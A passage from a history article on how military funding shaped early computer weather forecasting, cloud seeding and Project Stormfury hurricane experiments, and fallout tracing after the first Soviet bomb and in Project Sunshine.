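The unit then went back to the one-level barotropic model. It did not produce useful forecasts at first either, but White and colleagues explain that its simplicity made it easier to diagnose and improve. An error in a three-level forecast could come from the winds, the temperatures, the vertical motion or the interaction between levels, while the barotropic model had far fewer possible sources of error.

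### Two errors and how meteorologists fixed them

Wiin-Nielsen (1991), in *The birth of numerical weather prediction*, identifies the behavior of very long waves and the way the models calculated the wind as two major obstacles in the early experimental forecasts.

Carl-Gustaf Rossby's theory gives the speed of a wave in the upper winds:

speed = U − βL² ÷ 4π²

Here U is the average wind from the west, L is the length of the wave, and β (beta) is the rate at which the spin due to the earth's rotation increases toward the pole. At 45 degrees north, β is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per meter per second. If U is 20 meters per second, a wave 4,000 kilometers long, typical of a storm system, moves east at about 13 meters per second, which is realistic. But a wave 14,000 kilometers long, which fits twice around the globe at that latitude, should move west at about 60 meters per second, or more than 5,000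 kilometers a day.

Real waves of that size hardly move, because mountains and the temperature contrasts between land and sea tend to hold them in place. The barotropic model moved them quickly westward, which spoiled the rest of the forecast. The problem became more important when the unit extended its forecasts to most of the Northern Hemisphere, because a smaller map could not hold such waves.

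The original equation assumed that air never piled up or spread out horizontally. Meteorologists fixed the problem with a "divergent" model, which let the layer of air become deeper or shallower. Changing its depth also changes its spin, and this slows the wave:

corrected speed = original speed ÷ (1 + L² ÷ L₀²)

The length L₀ depends on the latitude and the depth of the layer, and is about 17,000 kilometers for a layer eight kilometers deep at 45 degrees north. The correction then slows the 4,000-kilometer wave by only about 5 percent, but it cuts the speed of the 14,000-kilometer wave from 60 to 36 meters per second. That is still much too fast, so modelers chose a stronger correction that fitted the observed weather.

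The second error came from calculating the wind from the height map. The models assumed an exact balance between pressure differences and the earth's rotation, which gives what meteorologists call the geostrophic wind:

wind speed = (g ÷ f) × slope of the pressure surface

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. The spin from the earth's rotation, f, increases toward the pole, so a slope that gives a wind of 20 meters per second at 45 degrees north gives only about 16 at 60 degrees. Air flowing north between two evenly spaced height lines would therefore pile up, which the barotropic equation did not allow. The formula also leaves out the force needed to make air follow a curve. Around a low with a radius of 1,000 kilometers, it might give a wind of 30 meters per second when the real one was about 24.

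Modelers replaced the formula with the balance equation, which accounts for curvature and gives a wind that does not make air pile up or spread out. The equation is harder to solve because it includes the wind multiplied by itself, so a computer has to start with a guess and improve it repeatedly.

The unit also changed how it prepared the starting data. Weather stations are scattered unevenly, while the model needed a value at every point on a regular grid. In 1950 people had read these values off hand-drawn maps. The unit's computer now did the work itself, a process called objective analysis. In a method that Cressman published in 1959, the computer starts with a first guess, usually an earlier forecast, and corrects it at each grid point using the nearby observations. An observation at distance d has this weight:

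weight = (R² − d²) ÷ (R² + d²)

R is the distance beyond which the computer ignores observations. If R is 1,000 kilometers, an observation 500 kilometers away has a weight of 0.6. The computer repeats the process with smaller values of R to fill in finer detail.

With these changes, better numerical methods and a faster IBM 704, the barotropic model finally produced useful forecasts in 1958. Weather Bureau forecasters began receiving them in time for their daily work.

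### When did the computer overtake people?

The Weather Bureau could measure its progress because it had been scoring its forecasts since before it had a computer. Hirano (1992), in *The National Meteorological Center's historical 36- (30-) hour S1 score record*, traces the record back to 1947. The formula for the S1 score uses the differences in pressure or height between neighboring places:

S1 = 100 × (sum of the errors in the differences) ÷ (sum of the forecast or observed differences, whichever is larger at each place)

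If the height really changes by 100 meters between two places and the forecast says 60, the error is 40 meters and the score for that pair is 40. Frederick Shuman ran the civilian forecasting center from 1964. Shuman (1977), in *Numerical Weather Prediction*, treats a map with a score of 20 as virtually perfect and one with a score of 70 as worthless. He converts the score to a percentage:

skill = 2 × (70 − S1)

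The table gives approximate scores for forecasts of the 500-hectopascal level, about 5.5 kilometers up, over North America. The first two S1 scores are converted back from Shuman's percentages. The 2018 figures follow from White and colleagues' statement that forecasts had reached or passed the old standard of perfection.

| Period | Length of forecast | S1 score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950s | 36 hours | 55 | 30% |
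| Mid-1970s | 36 hours | 40 | 60% |
| 2018 | 72 hours | about 20 | about 100% |
| 2018 | 36 hours | below 20 | above 100% |

A score can be better than "perfect" because the standard dates from 1954, when forecasts were checked against hand-drawn maps. Computer analyses are now more precise than those maps.

Two of the four ENIAC forecasts had scored 46, which is 48 percent on Shuman's scale. They covered 24 hours rather than 36, and were made for chosen dates, but such results help explain why people expected too much of the first daily forecasts.

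Yang says computer forecasts were starting to outperform human ones by 1960. This was mainly true of the upper air, where the barotropic model worked. Benjamin and colleagues note that forecasters still had to judge themselves what the predicted upper-air pattern would mean for surface weather and rainfall amounts. In September 1960 the civilian center set up a specialist group to forecast rainfall amounts using the computer's output. Shuman shows that the accuracy of its heavy rain forecasts rose sharply at once, then hardly improved for 15 years.

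The military services therefore benefited earlier than most of the public. A pilot planning a long flight could directly use a forecast of the wind at 5.5 kilometers, while a farmer needed to know whether it would rain. Public rain forecasts for Boston, Chicago and Washington did improve gradually until the mid-1960s, which Shuman attributes to computer forecasting.

### Why the unit split

The joint unit lasted less than four years. In January 1958 its civilian part merged with the National Weather Analysis Center, which had shared its site in Suitland, to form the National Meteorological Center. The Air Force set up its own computer center in Omaha, Nebraska, and the Navy set up one in Monterey, California.

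The government separated military from civilian uses of computer forecasting at the start of the year in which the forecasts first became useful. In *A Legacy of Predicting Weather and Climate Events*, Gillis attributes the split to early success, but given this timing, success can hardly be the whole explanation. The three services could share a computer while all were trying to get the same model working. Once they could expect usable forecasts, they had different customers to serve, and each wanted to control what the computer did each day.

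The civilian center collected observations from around the world and sent maps and forecasts to weather offices, airlines and other countries. The Air Force center was close to the headquarters of the nuclear bomber force and concentrated on the winds and clouds that mattered to aircraft. The Navy's center served ships and came to predict waves and ocean conditions as well as the weather. All three centers still used much of the same science and data. The military had helped pay for the first national forecasting computer, but the civilian center kept improving its models with its own staff and more powerful computers. By 1977 its computer was more than 500 times as fast as the IBM 701.

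### Sweden, Japan and Britain

Sweden started regular computer forecasts before the United States did, and its air force paid for them. Rossby had returned to Stockholm after the war and wanted to make daily forecasts there. He first approached the civilian weather service, but its leaders were skeptical and thought such experimental work belonged in a university. The head of the air force's weather center, Oskar Herlin, was more receptive. He thought conventional forecasts for the next day had stopped improving, and the cost was small compared with the military budget.

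In September 1954, some 45,000 Swedish troops held exercises that included tests of equipment to protect against nuclear weapons. The organizers needed to know where the wind would carry simulated fallout, and Rossby's group supplied computer forecasts of the upper air. Yang describes these as much more successful than those the forecasters made themselves. That December, the Royal Swedish Air Force Weather Service began computing the first routine real-time forecasts, which it made for the North Atlantic three times a week, according to History of Information. Bengtsson, Gustafsson and colleagues write that the civilian weather service did not begin its own long-term program until 1961.

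The Swedes used a barotropic model from the beginning. This probably helped them as much as the air force's money did, since the American unit also had military backing but lost time on more complicated models.

Japan had no comparable military patron. In 1954 Shigekata Syono's group at Tokyo University got its largest grant from the *Asahi* newspaper. The group had to use a computer built from electromechanical switches, which was far slower than one with vacuum tubes, but they were the first to apply barotropic models to typhoon tracks. In 1959 the government's weather agency bought an IBM 704 and started regular computer forecasts. Money remained short, and almost a dozen of Syono's students left for American universities in the 1950s and early 1960s.

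Britain had better prospects than Japan. Fred Bushby and Mavis Hinds made the country's first computer forecast in 1952, according to *History of numerical weather prediction* by the Met Office, the British weather service. But the Met Office had no computer of its own until 1959. It borrowed one from Lyons, a catering company, and later used Manchester University's on weekends. Reginald Sutcliffe, who directed the research, also preferred baroclinic models, which needed more computing than he could get. He said automatic forecasts would bring "little more joy" than repeating the multiplication table.

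The Met Office began regular computer forecasts only on November 2, 1965, after its new director, John Mason, overruled staff who wanted to wait another 6 to 12 months. He invited the press to watch. The forecast that day was very good, and the Met Office did not produce a better one for several months.

| Country | Main early patron of forecasting work | First computer for the weather service | Regular computer forecasts |
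|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Air force | Shared a national computer from 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy | 1955 | 1955, useful from 1958 |
| Japan | *Asahi* newspaper, then the government | 1959 | 1959 |
| Britain | Met Office, under the Air Ministry | 1959 | 1965 |

The first two countries to start daily computer forecasting both had military patrons willing to pay for an unproven method. This suggests that military money sped up adoption. Sweden is the best evidence, because its civilian weather service had already turned Rossby down. But four countries are too few to prove it, and Britain fits the pattern poorly. Its weather service was part of the Air Ministry, a military department, yet it started six years after Japan's civilian service. Access to a computer and the choice of a simple model seem to have mattered at least as much as who paid.

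Japan also does not show what would have happened without any military money. Syono's group built on methods that the US Navy had helped to fund, and the weather agency's IBM 704 was a successor to the 701, which IBM had developed mainly for defense customers.

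## Did military cloud seeding and hurricane modification work?

Seeding could turn some clouds to ice and cut clear lanes through them, but military-funded researchers never showed that it produced much extra rain. Their attempts to weaken hurricanes probably did nothing. The armed services began paying for this work in 1947, three years before the first computer forecasts. Vladimir Zworykin and John von Neumann had assumed that people would need to predict the weather before they could control it, but the chemists who started cloud seeding thought they could control it without predicting it first.

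### How ice makes a cloud rain

Cloud droplets often stay liquid well below freezing because a small droplet usually needs a suitable particle on which ice can start to form. Meteorologists call such water supercooled. In the 1930s Tor Bergeron, of the Norwegian group in Bergen, explained how a few ice crystals could turn a cloud of supercooled droplets into snow or rain.

Water molecules escape less easily from ice than from liquid water, so ice can survive in drier air. At −10°C, a droplet neither grows nor shrinks when the water vapor around it has a pressure of about 2.86 hectopascals. For ice the figure is only about 2.60. Air that is just moist enough for the droplets therefore holds about 10 percent more vapor than the ice needs, and the following happens:

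1. Vapor settles on the ice crystals, and they grow.
2. The air loses vapor and becomes too dry for the droplets, which start to evaporate.
3. The vapor from the droplets feeds the crystals, until the crystals are heavy enough to fall or the droplets are gone.

The crystals reach the ground as snow, or melt on the way down and arrive as rain. A typical cloud droplet is about 0.02 millimeters wide and hardly falls. A two-millimeter raindrop is 100 times as wide and contains as much water as a million droplets. Rain can also form without ice when droplets collide and merge, as happens in many tropical clouds.

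Seeding adds ice to a cloud that has plenty of supercooled water but too few crystals. It cannot supply the water, and too much seeding can even reduce the rain, because many crystals then share the same water and stay small.

Freezing also releases heat. If one gram of water freezes in each kilogram of air, the air warms by about a third of a degree Celsius. This warming can matter in a cloud whose rising air is only slightly warmer than its surroundings, and the hurricane experiments later relied on it.

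Vincent Schaefer discovered a practical way to make ice crystals in clouds in July 1946, at the General Electric (GE) laboratory in Schenectady, New York. He was breathing into a home freezer to make small clouds of supercooled droplets. When he put in a piece of dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) to make the freezer colder, the cloud filled with ice crystals. Dry ice is about −78°C, and it chills the air around it so much that droplets freeze without any particle to start them. That November, Schaefer dropped a few pounds of it from an airplane into a cloud over western Massachusetts and watched snow fall.

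His colleague Bernard Vonnegut soon found that silver iodide could also seed clouds. Its crystals are so similar to ice that water freezes on them at temperatures below about −5°C. Silver iodide was easier to use than dry ice because a burner on the ground could release it as smoke for the wind to carry.

### Project Cirrus

GE did not want to pay alone for experiments on real weather, or to be liable for the results. From 1947 to 1952 the Army Signal Corps and the Office of Naval Research (ONR) sponsored the work as Project Cirrus, and the Air Force provided airplanes. NOAA's *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment* instead names the Naval Research Laboratory, then part of ONR, as the Navy partner.

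*Make It Rain* (Harper, 2017) lists many uses the services saw for seeding, such as clearing fog from runways, opening holes in cloud so that pilots could find their airfields, and drying out an enemy's land with an untraceable weapon. It also describes a wide gap between the promoters of weather control and the people who studied weather. The promoters included some of the country's most famous scientists, such as von Neumann, the bomb designer Edward Teller and GE's Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, but none of them was a meteorologist. Most meteorologists wanted little to do with the subject, since they still had trouble forecasting the weather 36 hours ahead.

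Project Cirrus did best with flat layers of supercooled cloud. Crews dropped dry ice while flying along a line or around a racetrack pattern, and a clear lane of the same shape opened beneath them. Because clouds do not naturally break up in a racetrack shape, observers could rule out a natural cause without statistics.

The project's hurricane experiment was much harder to interpret. On October 13, 1947, two B-17 bombers and a third airplane flew to a storm about 415 miles east of Jacksonville, Florida. The storm had just crossed Florida and was heading out to sea, so it seemed safe to experiment on. The airplanes had no equipment for finding the eye, and the crew stayed out of the heaviest rain. They dropped 80 pounds of dry ice along a track of more than 100 miles over the outer clouds, then two loads of 50 pounds into one large cloud. The cloud layer below the first run began to break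 up, and the large cloud kept growing.

The next day the crew had trouble finding the storm. It had strengthened and turned sharply left, and was now moving west. On October 15 it struck Savannah, Georgia, where one person died. The storm did about $2 million of damage in Georgia and South Carolina, and people threatened to sue.

Langmuir made things worse for GE by announcing that he was "99% sure" the seeding had changed the storm's course. Francis Reichelderfer, the head of the Weather Bureau, asked three of his staff to look for an unseeded hurricane that had taken a similar path, and they found one. There is also evidence that the 1947 storm had begun to turn before the airplanes reached it. Langmuir's claim was implausible in any case, since the crew had treated a small part of the outer cloud and nobody could explain how that would redirect the whole storm. He was not discouraged,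 and said in a 1948 *Fortune* article that people would probably be able to prevent most hurricane damage within a year or two.

### Langmuir's weekly rain

Langmuir then tried to make rain in New Mexico. According to Ratha Tep, writing for the History channel, Langmuir ran a silver iodide burner near Albuquerque on a dry morning in July 1949. A cloud started forming 25 miles away at 8:30 and produced heavy rain, and a second cloud soon did the same. Langmuir credited the burner with both. Reichelderfer told Time that "in many cases the rain was due to natural causes".

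From December 1949, Langmuir's group ran a burner in New Mexico on a weekly schedule. He soon reported a seven-day cycle in rainfall, both nearby and as far away as the Ohio Valley. If the burner caused this cycle, it was changing the weather over much of the United States.

Seeding on a regular weekly schedule was a better test than seeding whenever the sky looked promising, but it had a serious flaw because natural weather could follow the same cycle by chance. Large weather systems often cross the United States several days apart, and they may arrive about once a week for weeks at a time. Weather Bureau researchers, including the statistician Glenn Brier, found similar seven-day patterns in rainfall records from before anyone had seeded a cloud.

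Langmuir's figures also looked stronger than they were because he had so many rain gauges. A single storm can wet dozens of gauges in Ohio and Kentucky on the same day, so if they all show more rain on Tuesdays, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens. He could have avoided both problems by tossing a coin each week to decide whether to run the burner, because natural weather would match the coin tosses only by chance.

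### The later trials and the Orville committee

The Weather Bureau and the three services sponsored more careful trials in the early 1950s. Sverre Petterssen, who had worked on forecasting for the Air Force, led the scientists who oversaw them. The Army's researchers confirmed that dry ice could clear layers of supercooled cloud. Jerome Spar, who ran a Navy-funded project at New York University to seed developing storms along the East Coast, found no detectable effect. The Weather Bureau seeded winter clouds in western Washington and could not show a clear increase in rain.

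Horace Byers and Roscoe Braham, of the Thunderstorm Project, and their colleague Louis Battan got a more encouraging result. They picked pairs of similar clouds over the Caribbean, chose one of each pair at random, and sprayed it with water. Spraying roughly doubled a cloud's chance of producing rain. The large sprayed drops collected smaller ones as they fell, so the method did not need ice. However, an airplane had to carry a great deal of water to treat a single cloud.

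Meanwhile, farmers and power companies in the West were paying commercial rainmakers. In 1953 Congress set up the Advisory Committee on Weather Control to find out whether the seeding worked. Howard Orville, a retired Navy captain who had run the Navy's weather service, chaired it. In its final report, at the end of 1957, the committee concluded that seeding winter storms over western mountains had increased precipitation by about 10 to 15 percent. It detected no increase over flatter country and had too little data to judge whether seeding could prevent hail.

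The mountain result made physical sense. Air that rises over a mountain range keeps producing supercooled water in roughly the same place, so a burner upwind has a good target. But the committee relied mostly on commercial projects, whose operators had chosen when to seed. It estimated how much rain would have fallen without seeding from the rainfall in a nearby area, using the relationship between the two areas in earlier years. If that relationship changed, or if operators tended to pick storms that favored the mountains, the committee could have credited seeding with rain it had not caused. Several statisticians therefore rejected the 10 to 15 percent figure.

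Clearing cold fog was the only use of cloud seeding that became routine. The Air Force seeded fog at some northern airfields, but most fog is too warm for the method to work. The military also seeded clouds over Southeast Asia and India in the 1960s, although rainmaking remained unproven.

### Why the government tried hurricanes again

After Savannah, officials avoided hurricane seeding for more than a decade. Public opinion began to change in 1954, when three hurricanes hit the eastern United States in a season that killed more than 193 people. According to Dorst's *The National Hurricane Research Project* (2007), Congress responded by funding radar and research, and the Weather Bureau started a hurricane research project under the meteorologist Robert Simpson. The Air Force lent the project three airplanes and their crews. Braham tested a new seeding device on a flight into Hurricane Daisy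 in 1958, but the project's leaders kept the test secret to avoid bad publicity.

Simpson thought hurricanes held large amounts of supercooled water. He had been on an airplane that iced up in a storm in 1947, and in 1960 his colleague Herbert Riehl rode in a Navy jet above Hurricane Donna and saw huge clouds towering around its center. These observations were suggestive, but neither man had measured how much of the water was still liquid.

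A Navy weapons laboratory at China Lake, California, was developing canisters that burned as they fell and released silver iodide. The Weather Bureau and the Navy tried them in Hurricane Esther in September 1961. On July 30, 1962, the Navy and the Department of Commerce, which oversaw the Weather Bureau, formally agreed to set up Project Stormfury. The National Science Foundation also supported the project, and the Air Force provided airplanes.

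Stormfury's patrons had overlapping interests. The Navy had ships and bases to protect and a new seeding device to test, and the Weather Bureau wanted to reduce damage on the coast. R. Cecil Gentry, who succeeded Joanne Simpson as Stormfury's director, made the economic case in *The Hurricane Modification Project* (1970). Hurricane damage had averaged $432 million a year in the 1960s. He calculated that a 10 percent cut in the damage from one storm as bad as Betsy, which had cost more than $1.4 billion in 1965, would repay ten years of research about ten times over. This implies that the research cost around $1.4 million a year.

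### How seeding was supposed to weaken a hurricane

A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of tall clouds around the calm eye. The 1961 plan was to seed the eyewall so that its supercooled water would freeze and release heat. Planners expected the heat to upset the flow of air into the storm and disrupt its circulation.

By 1963 the scientists had changed the theory. They now expected the eyewall to re-form farther from the center. Air spiraling into a hurricane speeds up for the same reason that a skater spins faster by pulling in her arms. It roughly conserves its angular momentum, so:

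wind speed × distance from the center ≈ constant

If a hurricane's strongest winds blow at 50 meters per second, 20 kilometers from the center, the product of speed and distance is 1,000. That product stays constant if the air keeps its angular momentum as it moves inward, so air that can come no closer than 25 kilometers reaches only 1,000 ÷ 25 = 40 meters per second, a fifth less. The force of wind depends on the square of its speed, so the force falls by 36 percent. The earth's rotation changes the calculated speed by less than 1 percent at such short distances. Friction matters more because it reduces the air's angular momentum on the way in.

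Before the 1969 season the scientists revised the plan again. Stanley Rosenthal, of the National Hurricane Research Laboratory in Miami, had built a computer model of a hurricane in which adding heat just outside the ring of strongest winds reduced those winds by about 15 percent. The new plan was to seed from the strongest winds outward. Clouds there would grow, draw in some of the air feeding the eyewall, and eventually replace it. Rosenthal and Moss (1971), in *Numerical Experiments of Relevance to Project STORMFURY*, later confirmed that heating just beyond the eyewall weakened the model's surface winds fastest.

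The model treated a hurricane as perfectly round and represented individual clouds very simply. It could not predict whether seeding would change a storm's path, which the public had feared since 1947. The scientists also chose how much heat to add, so the model could not show whether real seeding would release that much.

### Which storms the project could seed

Because of the Savannah storm, Stormfury had strict safety rules. In 1969, crews could seed a hurricane only if there was at most a 10 percent chance of its center coming within 50 miles of populated land in the next 24 hours. According to the U.S. Naval Weather Service Command and National Hurricane Research Laboratory's *Project Stormfury* (1970), the rule also had a scientific purpose, because land changes a hurricane's structure and this would have hidden any effect of the seeding.

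Storms also had to be within range of the airplanes, and few were both far enough from land and close enough to a base. From 1964 to 1968 the project seeded no hurricanes. Betsy in 1965 and Faith in 1966 passed just outside the permitted area. Officials enlarged the area in 1967 and again in 1968, but hurricanes still missed it. The crews practiced on ordinary tropical clouds while they waited. Joanne Simpson directed the project in 1965 and 1966, then left because she was tired of the controversy and publicity.

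In the end the experimenters seeded only four hurricanes, on two days each:

| Hurricane | Where they seeded | What they observed |
|---|---|---|
| Esther, 1961 | Eyewall, once a day | Weaker winds and a changed eyewall after the first seeding |
| Beulah, 1963 | Eyewall, once a day | Canisters missed on the first day; the expected changes followed on the second |
| Debbie, 1969 | From the strongest winds outward, five times a day | Strongest winds fell by 31 percent and 15 percent |
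| Ginger, 1971 | Outer bands of cloud | No clear effect |

Hurricane Ginger was a poor subject for seeding because it was broad and weak, with few of the tall clouds that the theory required. The crews seeded it mainly because no better storm was available.

### Hurricane Debbie

Debbie was the best test the project ever had. On August 18, 1969, the storm was about 650 nautical miles from the Navy's base in Puerto Rico, near the limit of the airplanes' range. Thirteen airplanes took part, nine of them from the Navy. Five Navy jets crossed the eye at 33,000 feet, about two hours apart, and each dropped 208 canisters of silver iodide into the clouds on the far side. About 6 percent of the canisters failed to fire. Gentry gives the amount in each canister as 190 grams in one account and slightly more than 120 in another, so the total for the day was between 125 and 200 kilograms.

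Other airplanes crossed the storm repeatedly at 12,000 feet to measure the wind. The strongest wind was 98 knots (113 miles per hour) before the first seeding and 68 knots five hours after the last. The storm began to strengthen again about eight hours after the last seeding, and the crews returned on August 20. This time the strongest wind fell from 99 knots to 84.

Gentry called the results encouraging but acknowledged that Debbie might have weakened on its own. He looked at 502 periods of similar length in other storms, and central pressure had risen as fast as it did on August 18 in only 9 percent of them. The smaller drop in wind speed on August 20 was more common, though he thought such drops happened on well under half of hurricane days.

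Gentry also had some weaker evidence from radar. On August 20 Debbie's eye was oval and slowly rotating. The rotation slowed within ten minutes of each seeding and sped up about an hour and a half later. Each full turn took about two hours, roughly the time between seedings. Gentry took the match as a possible sign that the seeding had worked, but this evidence has the same weakness as Langmuir's weekly rain, because an eye that naturally turned every two hours would have matched the seeding schedule anyway.

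An outside panel of five scientists reviewed the results, including Edward Lorenz of MIT and Jerome Spar, who had found no effect from seeding East Coast storms. The panel wanted more experiments but warned that the results from Hurricane Debbie did not justify seeding hurricanes as a routine service. It said further analysis of the data probably could not prove that seeding had weakened the storm.

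The panel's first recommendation was to get airplanes that could measure liquid water and ice in the eyewall between 20,000 and 35,000 feet. After three seeded hurricanes, the project still had not established that there was enough supercooled water for seeding to freeze. It had planned to take such measurements in Debbie, but the airplane carrying the instruments had engine trouble and could not climb high enough.

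The experiment on Debbie also tied up many of the available airplanes while Hurricane Camille was intensifying in the Gulf of Mexico, a drawback Gentry left out of his calculation. Two Navy airplanes that had stayed behind could not get into Camille at a critical time, so Robert Simpson, by then head of the hurricane forecast office, had to persuade the Air Force to send one from California. That airplane measured Camille's strength before the storm devastated the Gulf coast.

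### Why the results fell apart

The Navy and the Air Force left Stormfury after the 1972 season, taking most of the airplanes with them. The civilian scientists wanted to move the project to the Pacific, where there are more storms, but diplomatic problems and fear of lawsuits prevented it. They therefore spent the rest of the decade studying unseeded hurricanes. In 1976 and 1977 the government's new ocean and weather agency, NOAA, received two P-3 airplanes with much better instruments.

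In 1985 Hugh Willoughby and three colleagues, all from the laboratory that had run Stormfury, published a reassessment of the project. NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* summarizes their two main objections. Hurricanes contained a lot of natural ice and very little supercooled water, and unseeded hurricanes often went through the same changes that seeding was meant to cause.

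The lack of supercooled water was probably enough on its own to make Stormfury fail. Air in a hurricane usually rises more slowly than in a big thunderstorm over land, so much of the water falls out as rain before it gets high enough to freeze. Ice already in the storm then freezes much of what remains. *Extra large particle images at 40,000 ft. in a hurricane eyewall* (Black and Heymsfield 2002) describes the usual finding that eyewalls have almost no liquid water colder than about −5°C. Silver iodide starts to work at about that temperature, so the canisters mostly released it into cloud that had already frozen. Hurricane Emily in 1987 had lightning and unusually strong updrafts of about 20 meters per second, and may have had more supercooled water, but Stormfury had no way to pick out such storms.

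The second objection explains why the early results looked so good. In many strong hurricanes, a new ring of clouds naturally forms outside the eyewall and cuts off its supply of warm, moist air. The old eyewall collapses, and the strongest winds weaken and move outward. The new ring then usually contracts, and the storm may strengthen again. *Secondary eyewall formation in two idealized, full-physics modeled hurricanes* (Terwey and Montgomery, 2008) reports that more than half of major tropical cyclones go through this process at least once.

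Debbie had two eyewalls on August 20, about 10 and 20 nautical miles from the center. Gentry thought this made the storm's response more impressive, because the inner winds weakened first and the outer winds declined only after a seeding beyond the outer wall. Today a meteorologist would see two eyewalls as a sign that the outer one was already replacing the inner one.

Eight days of seeding were far too few to distinguish an effect of seeding from natural changes. Winds fell by 10 to 30 percent on four of the eight days. Suppose unseeded hurricanes weaken this much on 30 percent of days, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then eight independent days without seeding would include four or more such days about 19 percent of the time. Days in the same hurricane are not really independent, which weakens the evidence further.

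The project's scientists had also attributed the four days without a response to seeding mistakes or poor choices of storm. Some of these explanations were reasonable, since the canisters had missed Beulah on the first day. But even a useless treatment will look effective if only the days with a response count.

A larger experiment could have avoided these problems, but it would have taken too long. If seeding raised the chance of weakening from 30 to 50 percent, researchers would have needed about 93 seeded and 93 unseeded days to have a good chance of detecting the effect. At Stormfury's rate of eight seeded days in about ten years, that would have taken more than a century. The National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction* puts the number of experiments needed at several hundred. Stormfury officially ended in 1983.

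### What survived

Stormfury's scientists needed to know how hurricanes behave naturally, and this research proved much more valuable than the seeding. Crews flew into storms such as Inez in 1966 to collect data for comparison, which gave scientists a detailed picture of a strong hurricane. In the early 1980s the laboratory behind this research started dropping instruments into the air around hurricanes to measure the winds that steer them. The success of these flights led NOAA to buy a high-altitude jet in 1996 and make such flights a regular part of forecasting.

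Stormfury was one reason for the two P-3s. Another was the trouble over Hurricane Camille, which had shown how poor the hurricane airplanes were. By the end of 2006 the laboratory and its predecessors had sponsored 1,729 research flights. Richard Anthes, who had helped Rosenthal build a three-dimensional hurricane model, continued to develop it at Penn State and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Dorst traces MM5, a widely used regional weather model, to this work.

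Research on cloud seeding shrank in the 1980s. Stormfury had failed, and a long civilian experiment on summer clouds in Florida had not shown that seeding increased rain.

The evidence for seeding is now strongest for winter clouds over mountains, which the Orville committee had also considered most promising. In 2017 researchers in Idaho released silver iodide from an airplane flying back and forth across the wind, and radar showed snow forming in a matching zigzag. As with Project Cirrus's racetracks, the shape ruled out a natural cause. It is harder to show how much snow seeding adds over a whole winter. In December 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed studies whose estimates of extra precipitation ranged from zero to 20 percent. It concluded that reliable information on the effect was still scarce, partly because nobody can know exactly how much would have fallen without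 seeding.

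## What did nuclear fallout reveal about the movement of air and sea?

Nuclear fallout showed that fine debris in the lower stratosphere usually returns to the ground within a year or two, mostly outside the tropics. The stratosphere is the layer above most weather, and it begins at about 10 kilometers near the poles and 17 kilometers near the equator. Fallout also showed that air high above the equator mixes only slowly between the hemispheres. Radioactive carbon from the same explosions later helped scientists measure how quickly the sea and plants exchange carbon with the air.

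Cloud-seeding researchers had struggled to tell the effects of seeding from natural changes. Bomb debris was much easier to recognize, because strontium-90 and many other products of nuclear explosions hardly exist in nature. Meteorologists could use them as tracers, substances whose spread shows how air or water moves. The Air Force funded this research because it wanted to know when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and the AEC did so because it had to estimate the harm from American tests.

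### The first Soviet bomb

In September 1947 the Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, made the air arm responsible for detecting foreign nuclear explosions. The wind would carry debris out of the Soviet Union, so the Air Force fitted filter papers to B-29s that already flew weather patrols. According to Physics Today (1996), three squadrons covered routes that included Japan, Alaska and the North Pole.

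On September 3, 1949, one of these airplanes flew from Japan to Alaska. A filter exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet gave 85 counts per minute on a radiation counter, above the alert threshold of 50. A second filter from the same flight gave 153, according to Northrup and Rock's 1966 article in the CIA's classified journal. The previous 111 alerts had all been false alarms. By September 16 the Air Force had made 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples.

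Chemists could date the debris because a nuclear explosion makes many radioactive substances at once, and each decays at its own rate. Half of the barium-140 decays in 12.8 days, while half of the strontium-90 takes about 28 years, so the ratio of barium to strontium halves roughly every 12.8 days. If a sample has a quarter of the original ratio, the explosion happened about 26 days earlier. Tracerlab, a Boston company under contract to the Air Force, compared several substances this way, and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory checked its findings. The Navy also found debris in rainwater from Alaska and Washington, D.C.

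The Weather Bureau's Special Projects Section, founded in 1948 under the meteorologist Lester Machta, traced the debris back to its source. Starting from where an airplane had encountered the debris, the staff used wind charts to find where that air had been some hours earlier, then repeated the step until they reached a likely test site. Small errors in the wind estimates add up along the path. *Linking Earth and Sky* (2024), from NOAA's Air Resources Laboratory, puts the error in 1949 at about 5 percent of the path's length, compared with a typical 20 percent. On a 5,000-kilometer path, those errors would be 250 and 1,000 kilometers.

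Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records, writes that the Bureau's analysts placed the explosion between August 27 and 29. The Soviet Union had tested its bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29. The CIA had considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first test, and repeated that estimate three days before President Truman announced the discovery.

The detection program had nearly lost its funding. Its managers first asked for $30 million, and the Defense Department's Research and Development Board cut this to $6 million. Northrup and Rock report that in mid-September 1949, while chemists were still analyzing the samples, the board ordered a stop to further spending. Someone who knew about the samples persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order.

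### Project Sunshine

Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, made fallout a worldwide problem. Debris from explosions of less than a megaton mostly stays in the troposphere, the layer where weather occurs, and rain removes it in about a month. Larger explosions push much of their debris into the stratosphere, above the rain.

Strontium-90 worried scientists most, because the body treats it like calcium and stores it in bone. It also made an excellent tracer. An explosion first produces krypton-90, a gas, which turns into strontium-90 within minutes. By then much of the other material has condensed into larger particles, so the strontium tends to end up in very small ones, which hardly fall under their own weight and move with the air.

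In the summer of 1953 the AEC and the Air Force sponsored a study of the long-term danger of fallout at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California. Willard Libby, the University of Chicago chemist who had invented radiocarbon dating, led it. RAND's report, *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* (1953), called for measurements of strontium-90 around the world. The AEC took up the idea as Project Sunshine, and its scientists collected soil, alfalfa, milk products, rainwater and human bones. They measured contamination in "Sunshine units" of 2.2 radioactive decays per minute per gram of calcium. The report was secret, and RAND issued an unclassified version only about three years later.

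The AEC was paying for research on a hazard it had created, as AI companies do when they study the risks of their own products. It wanted to keep testing, and it held much of the information that outsiders needed to judge whether testing was safe. But it was also the only agency with a strong reason to spend a lot on the question. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Fallout from nuclear weapons tests* (1959) gives a figure of about $2.6 million for that year's research on where and how fast fallout came down.

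### Libby against Machta

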